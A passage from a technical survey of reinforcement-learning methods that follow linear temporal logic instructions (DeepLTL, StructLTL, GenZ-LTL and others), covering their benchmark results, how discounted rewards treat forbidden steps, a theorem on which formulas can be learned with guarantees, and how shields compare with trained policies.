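A product of this kind handles one formula. Another formula has another automaton, whose states mean nothing to a policy trained on the first. DeepLTL therefore describes the automaton's state as a list of labels to reach and labels to avoid on the way. For "blue next", the list has two steps:

1. Reach {blue} and avoid {green}.
2. Reach {green} and avoid nothing.

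The agent trains only on random lists, never on formulas. It receives a reward of 1 for completing a list and −1 for meeting a label it should avoid, which also ends the attempt. The lists get longer and harder as the agent improves.

When a user supplies a formula, the software builds the automaton and searches for every path to a loop through an accepting state. It turns each path into a list and uses the value function, the agent's learned estimate of future reward, to pick the most promising one. It chooses again whenever the automaton changes state.

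Jackermeier and Abate tested DeepLTL in three simulated environments. LetterWorld is a grid of 49 squares with 12 letters that each appear twice. In ZoneEnv, a robot with distance sensors steers between coloured zones. FlatWorld has overlapping regions, so several propositions can hold at once. They compared DeepLTL with LTL2Action, which encodes the formula's syntax directly, and GCRL-LTL, which trains a policy to reach one proposition at a time. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the five or six complex formulas in each environment.

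| Environment | LTL2Action | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LetterWorld | 41–79% | 82–100% | 97–100% |
| ZoneEnv | 14–93% | 85–89% | 90–98% |
| FlatWorld | 7–100% | 0–82% | 86–100% |

DeepLTL also handled tasks much longer than those it was trained on. The training lists in LetterWorld had at most three steps, yet the agent reached 12 letters in the required order in 98% of runs.

### Boolean formulas in place of lists

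Lists of labels become unwieldy when many propositions can hold at once. With four propositions a, b, c and d, the condition "a holds and c does not" covers four labels: {a}, {a, b}, {a, d} and {a, b, d}. DeepLTL treats these as four separate items. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Giuri, Jackermeier and Abate, 2025) gives the policy the formula a ∧ ¬c instead. A policy that has learned to reach a and to reach b can then use both skills when it receives a ∧ b.

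They tested this in ChessWorld, where the agent is a white king and a proposition such as "queen" holds on every square that the black queen occupies or attacks. On seven groups of finite tasks, their method's average success rate ranged from 74% to 99%, compared with 67% to 99% for DeepLTL. DeepLTL did slightly better on one group.

The gap looked much larger on one group of endless tasks, at 86% for the newer method against 40% for DeepLTL, but the results depended heavily on luck in training. Each average comes from five training runs, with standard deviations of 28 and 49 points. The newer method's figures match four runs that always succeeded and one that succeeded 30% of the time, and DeepLTL's match two runs that always succeeded and three that never did.

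A longer paper under the same title, by Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues (2026), names the method StructLTL and adds an attention mechanism that lets the policy take later steps into account. In one environment, all green zones vanish as soon as the robot enters a purple one, so a robot that must reach a green zone later has to avoid purple zones until then. On the three tasks that required such foresight, StructLTL succeeded in 92% to 94% of runs and DeepLTL in 78% to 89%. In a simulated warehouse, agents were trained on conditions that joined at most two propositions and tested on conditions that joined three. StructLTL succeeded in 77% to 97% of runs, depending on the task, and DeepLTL in 4% to 78%.

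### Foresight and vocabulary

Papers on these methods use different tasks and code, which makes their figures hard to compare. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *Jaxolotl*, reimplemented six methods and trained each ten times on the same tasks. Besides the four methods above, they included two others:

- GenZ-LTL, from Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025), in *One Subgoal at a Time*, gives the policy only the current step of the list. Where it can, it also merges the robot's sensor readings into one "reach" signal and one "avoid" signal.
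- SemLTL, from Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues (2026), in *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions*, uses automata whose states carry structured information about the task.

| Method | LetterWorld | ZoneEnv | Robot arm | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | 42% | 43% | 4% | 34% |
| GCRL-LTL | 94% | 93% | 55% | not applicable |
| DeepLTL | 87% | 92% | 51% | 80% |
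| SemLTL | 79% | 83% | 51% | 83% |
| StructLTL | 90% | 95% | 94% | 96% |
| GenZ-LTL, merged signals | 99% | 100% | 100% | not applicable |
| GenZ-LTL, full observation | 93% | 96% | 45% | 84% |

GenZ-LTL with merged signals has the best scores, but someone has to design the merging by hand for each environment, and it does not work in the warehouse. GenZ-LTL is also short-sighted. In one test, the agent had to choose between two one-way conveyor belts at the start, and only one led to the last item on its list. Whenever the list had more than one item, GenZ-LTL and GCRL-LTL chose the right belt only half the time.

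Methods that consider the whole task struggle instead with large or unfamiliar sets of propositions. When Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate added propositions to the robot-arm environment without changing the test tasks, every method except GenZ-LTL with merged signals got worse. StructLTL was the best of the others up to nine propositions and then declined sharply. These policies can follow new formulas, but only over a small set of propositions they already know. *SpecRLBench* (2026), another benchmark, lists adapting to unseen propositions among the open problems.

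All six methods also assume an accurate labelling function, which reads the simulator's true state. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) addresses the case where the agent does not know what the propositions refer to. *SpecMAGIC* (2026) extends the approach to several agents, using a central planner to assign them reach-and-avoid steps.

### How training treats a forbidden step

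When a violation gives a reward of −1, the agent can still gain by risking one to finish sooner. In ZoneEnv, DeepLTL multiplies the value of a reward by 0.998 for each step of delay. Suppose a safe detour takes 200 steps, while a shortcut takes 100 but ends in a forbidden zone with probability p. The detour has an expected return of 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 0.67, and the shortcut has one of (1 − 2p) × 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 0.82 × (1 − 2p). The agent therefore does better on the shortcut whenever p is below about 9%.

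The same thing can happen on endless tasks, where the agent earns rewards for visits to accepting states. In an example from Jackermeier and Abate, action a always leads to a loop that visits an accepting state every second step. Action b has a 99% chance of leading to a loop that visits one at every step and a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, for a and 0.99/(1 − 0.9) = 9.9 for b. The agent therefore prefers b, although only a satisfies the formula with certainty. Discounting only the visits to accepting states, and not the steps between them, reverses this preference but gives the agent no reason to hurry. Jackermeier and Abate want the agent to be quick as well, so they discount every step.

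Guo and colleagues argue that negative rewards are ineffective for safety, and treat the labels to avoid as a constraint. Where the agent can avoid a violation, their training objective excludes every policy that risks one and maximises reward among the rest. In practice, it isn't known in advance where violations are avoidable, so the algorithm limits an average over sampled states instead, and a trained policy can still break the rule.

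Jackermeier and Abate designed one test for safety. The robot had to avoid blue until it reached green or yellow, and also visit magenta, in a layout where yellow was the safer choice. DeepLTL succeeded in 79.6% of runs, LTL2Action in 50.2%, and GCRL-LTL, which ignores the forbidden zone when it plans, in 9.2%. Taking the rule into account during planning clearly helped, but DeepLTL still failed in about a fifth of the runs.

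### What no learner can guarantee

More training would probably improve these figures, but for most formulas it cannot lead to a guarantee. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, proved this for agents that learn about an unknown environment by acting in it. (This Yang is not the Yang of the Safety Chip.)

In a small example that shows the main idea, an agent can press either of two buttons as often as it likes. Each press of the first button leads to a good state with probability p, and each press of the second leads to a bad state with probability p. Otherwise, nothing happens. Both states are permanent. In a second environment, the buttons are swapped, and the agent does not know which environment it is in.

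Suppose the formula is F good. Pressing the right button again and again satisfies it with probability 1, and pressing the wrong one satisfies it with probability 0. After N presses in training, the agent has seen nothing happen with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. In that case the two environments look identical, and no choice is near-optimal in both. To keep the probability of learning a bad policy to at most δ, the agent needs at least

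N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

presses. For δ = 5%, that is 230 presses when p is 1%, 2,302 when p is 0.1%, and about 2.3 million when p is one in a million. The agent does not know p, so however many presses it makes, there is an environment in which they are too few.

The theorem extends this to all of LTL. It concerns algorithms that, with high probability, learn a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is as close to the best possible as the user likes. The number of samples may depend on the size of the environment and the required precision, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. Such an algorithm exists exactly when the formula is "finitary", meaning that a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it.

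Finitary formulas avoid this problem because a transition too rare to show up in training is also too rare to matter over a fixed number of steps. If p is one in a million, the wrong button has a 0.005% chance of doing harm within 50 presses, but it is certain to do harm eventually if the run never ends.

This result divides formulas differently than the distinction between safety and liveness does. In the button example, the safety formula G ¬bad is as hard to learn as the liveness formula F good, because the right button satisfies both with probability 1 and the wrong button satisfies neither.

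| Formula | Kind of property | Learnable with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| auth ∨ X auth | safety | yes |
| G(refund → approved) | safety | no |
| G(open → (closed ∨ X closed ∨ X X closed)) | safety | no |
| F closed | liveness | no |
| ¬read U auth | neither | no |

The ticket rule in the third row sets a deadline for each ticket, but the G operator applies that deadline to every ticket in an endless run. All finitary formulas are safety formulas, and the only liveness property among them is the trivial one that every run satisfies.

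Yang, Littman and Carbin also ran several existing algorithms on the button environments, with p between 10% and 0.1%. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

### Ways around the theorem

The simplest response is to limit the length of each run, which suits most software agents. If every customer-service session ends within 200 steps, every LTLf formula can be judged true or false by then, so the positive half of the theorem applies. The guarantee then covers each session separately, and a risk of violation that is small enough to accept in one session can still lead to many violations over a year.

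Another reply is to assume more about the environment. In the button example, 2,302 presses are enough if p is known to be at least 0.1%. A designer may know such a bound for a simulator but will rarely know one for customers or the weather.

Discounting changes the objective instead. An agent with discounted rewards gives little weight to the distant future, so rare events matter less, and algorithms with guarantees exist for ordinary discounted rewards. Yang, Littman and Carbin conjecture that such algorithms also exist for objectives that approximate LTL by discounting. With these objectives, however, the agent may prefer a policy that breaks the formula more often, such as taking action b above. Littman and colleagues changed the objective in another way in 2017, when they proposed a variant of LTL with operators that expire.

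An algorithm can also return the best policy it finds within a time limit, along with a bound on how far that policy might be from optimal. The bound is valid, but in the worst case it is too loose to rule out any result.

The theorem concerns guarantees that hold in every environment, so training can still succeed in a particular one. DeepLTL and StructLTL often succeed on formulas outside the finitary class. But the theorem does imply that good results in training cannot rule out a rare event that never occurred during training.

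### Training compared with enforcement and proof

A trained policy tends to satisfy its formula. That may be enough for a task, since the agent can often try again, but not for a rule that must always hold, because even rare failures add up over many runs.

A shield with correct labels and a correct model blocks the forbidden step however strongly the policy favours it. It also avoids the learning problem in the button example. If the model lists which button can lead to the bad state, the shield blocks that button from the start, even if p is unknown and no button has been pressed. A proof about a small trained network likewise covers every run in the model.

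Training can make the agent good at finishing the task, which a shield cannot do. In the corridor example, the formula splits into ¬green W blue, which a shield can enforce, and F(blue ∧ F green), which the policy has to achieve. A shield and a trained policy are easy to combine because the software that runs DeepLTL or StructLTL already tracks the automaton and identifies which labels would break the formula. To add a shield, a developer still needs a model of which actions can lead to those labels.
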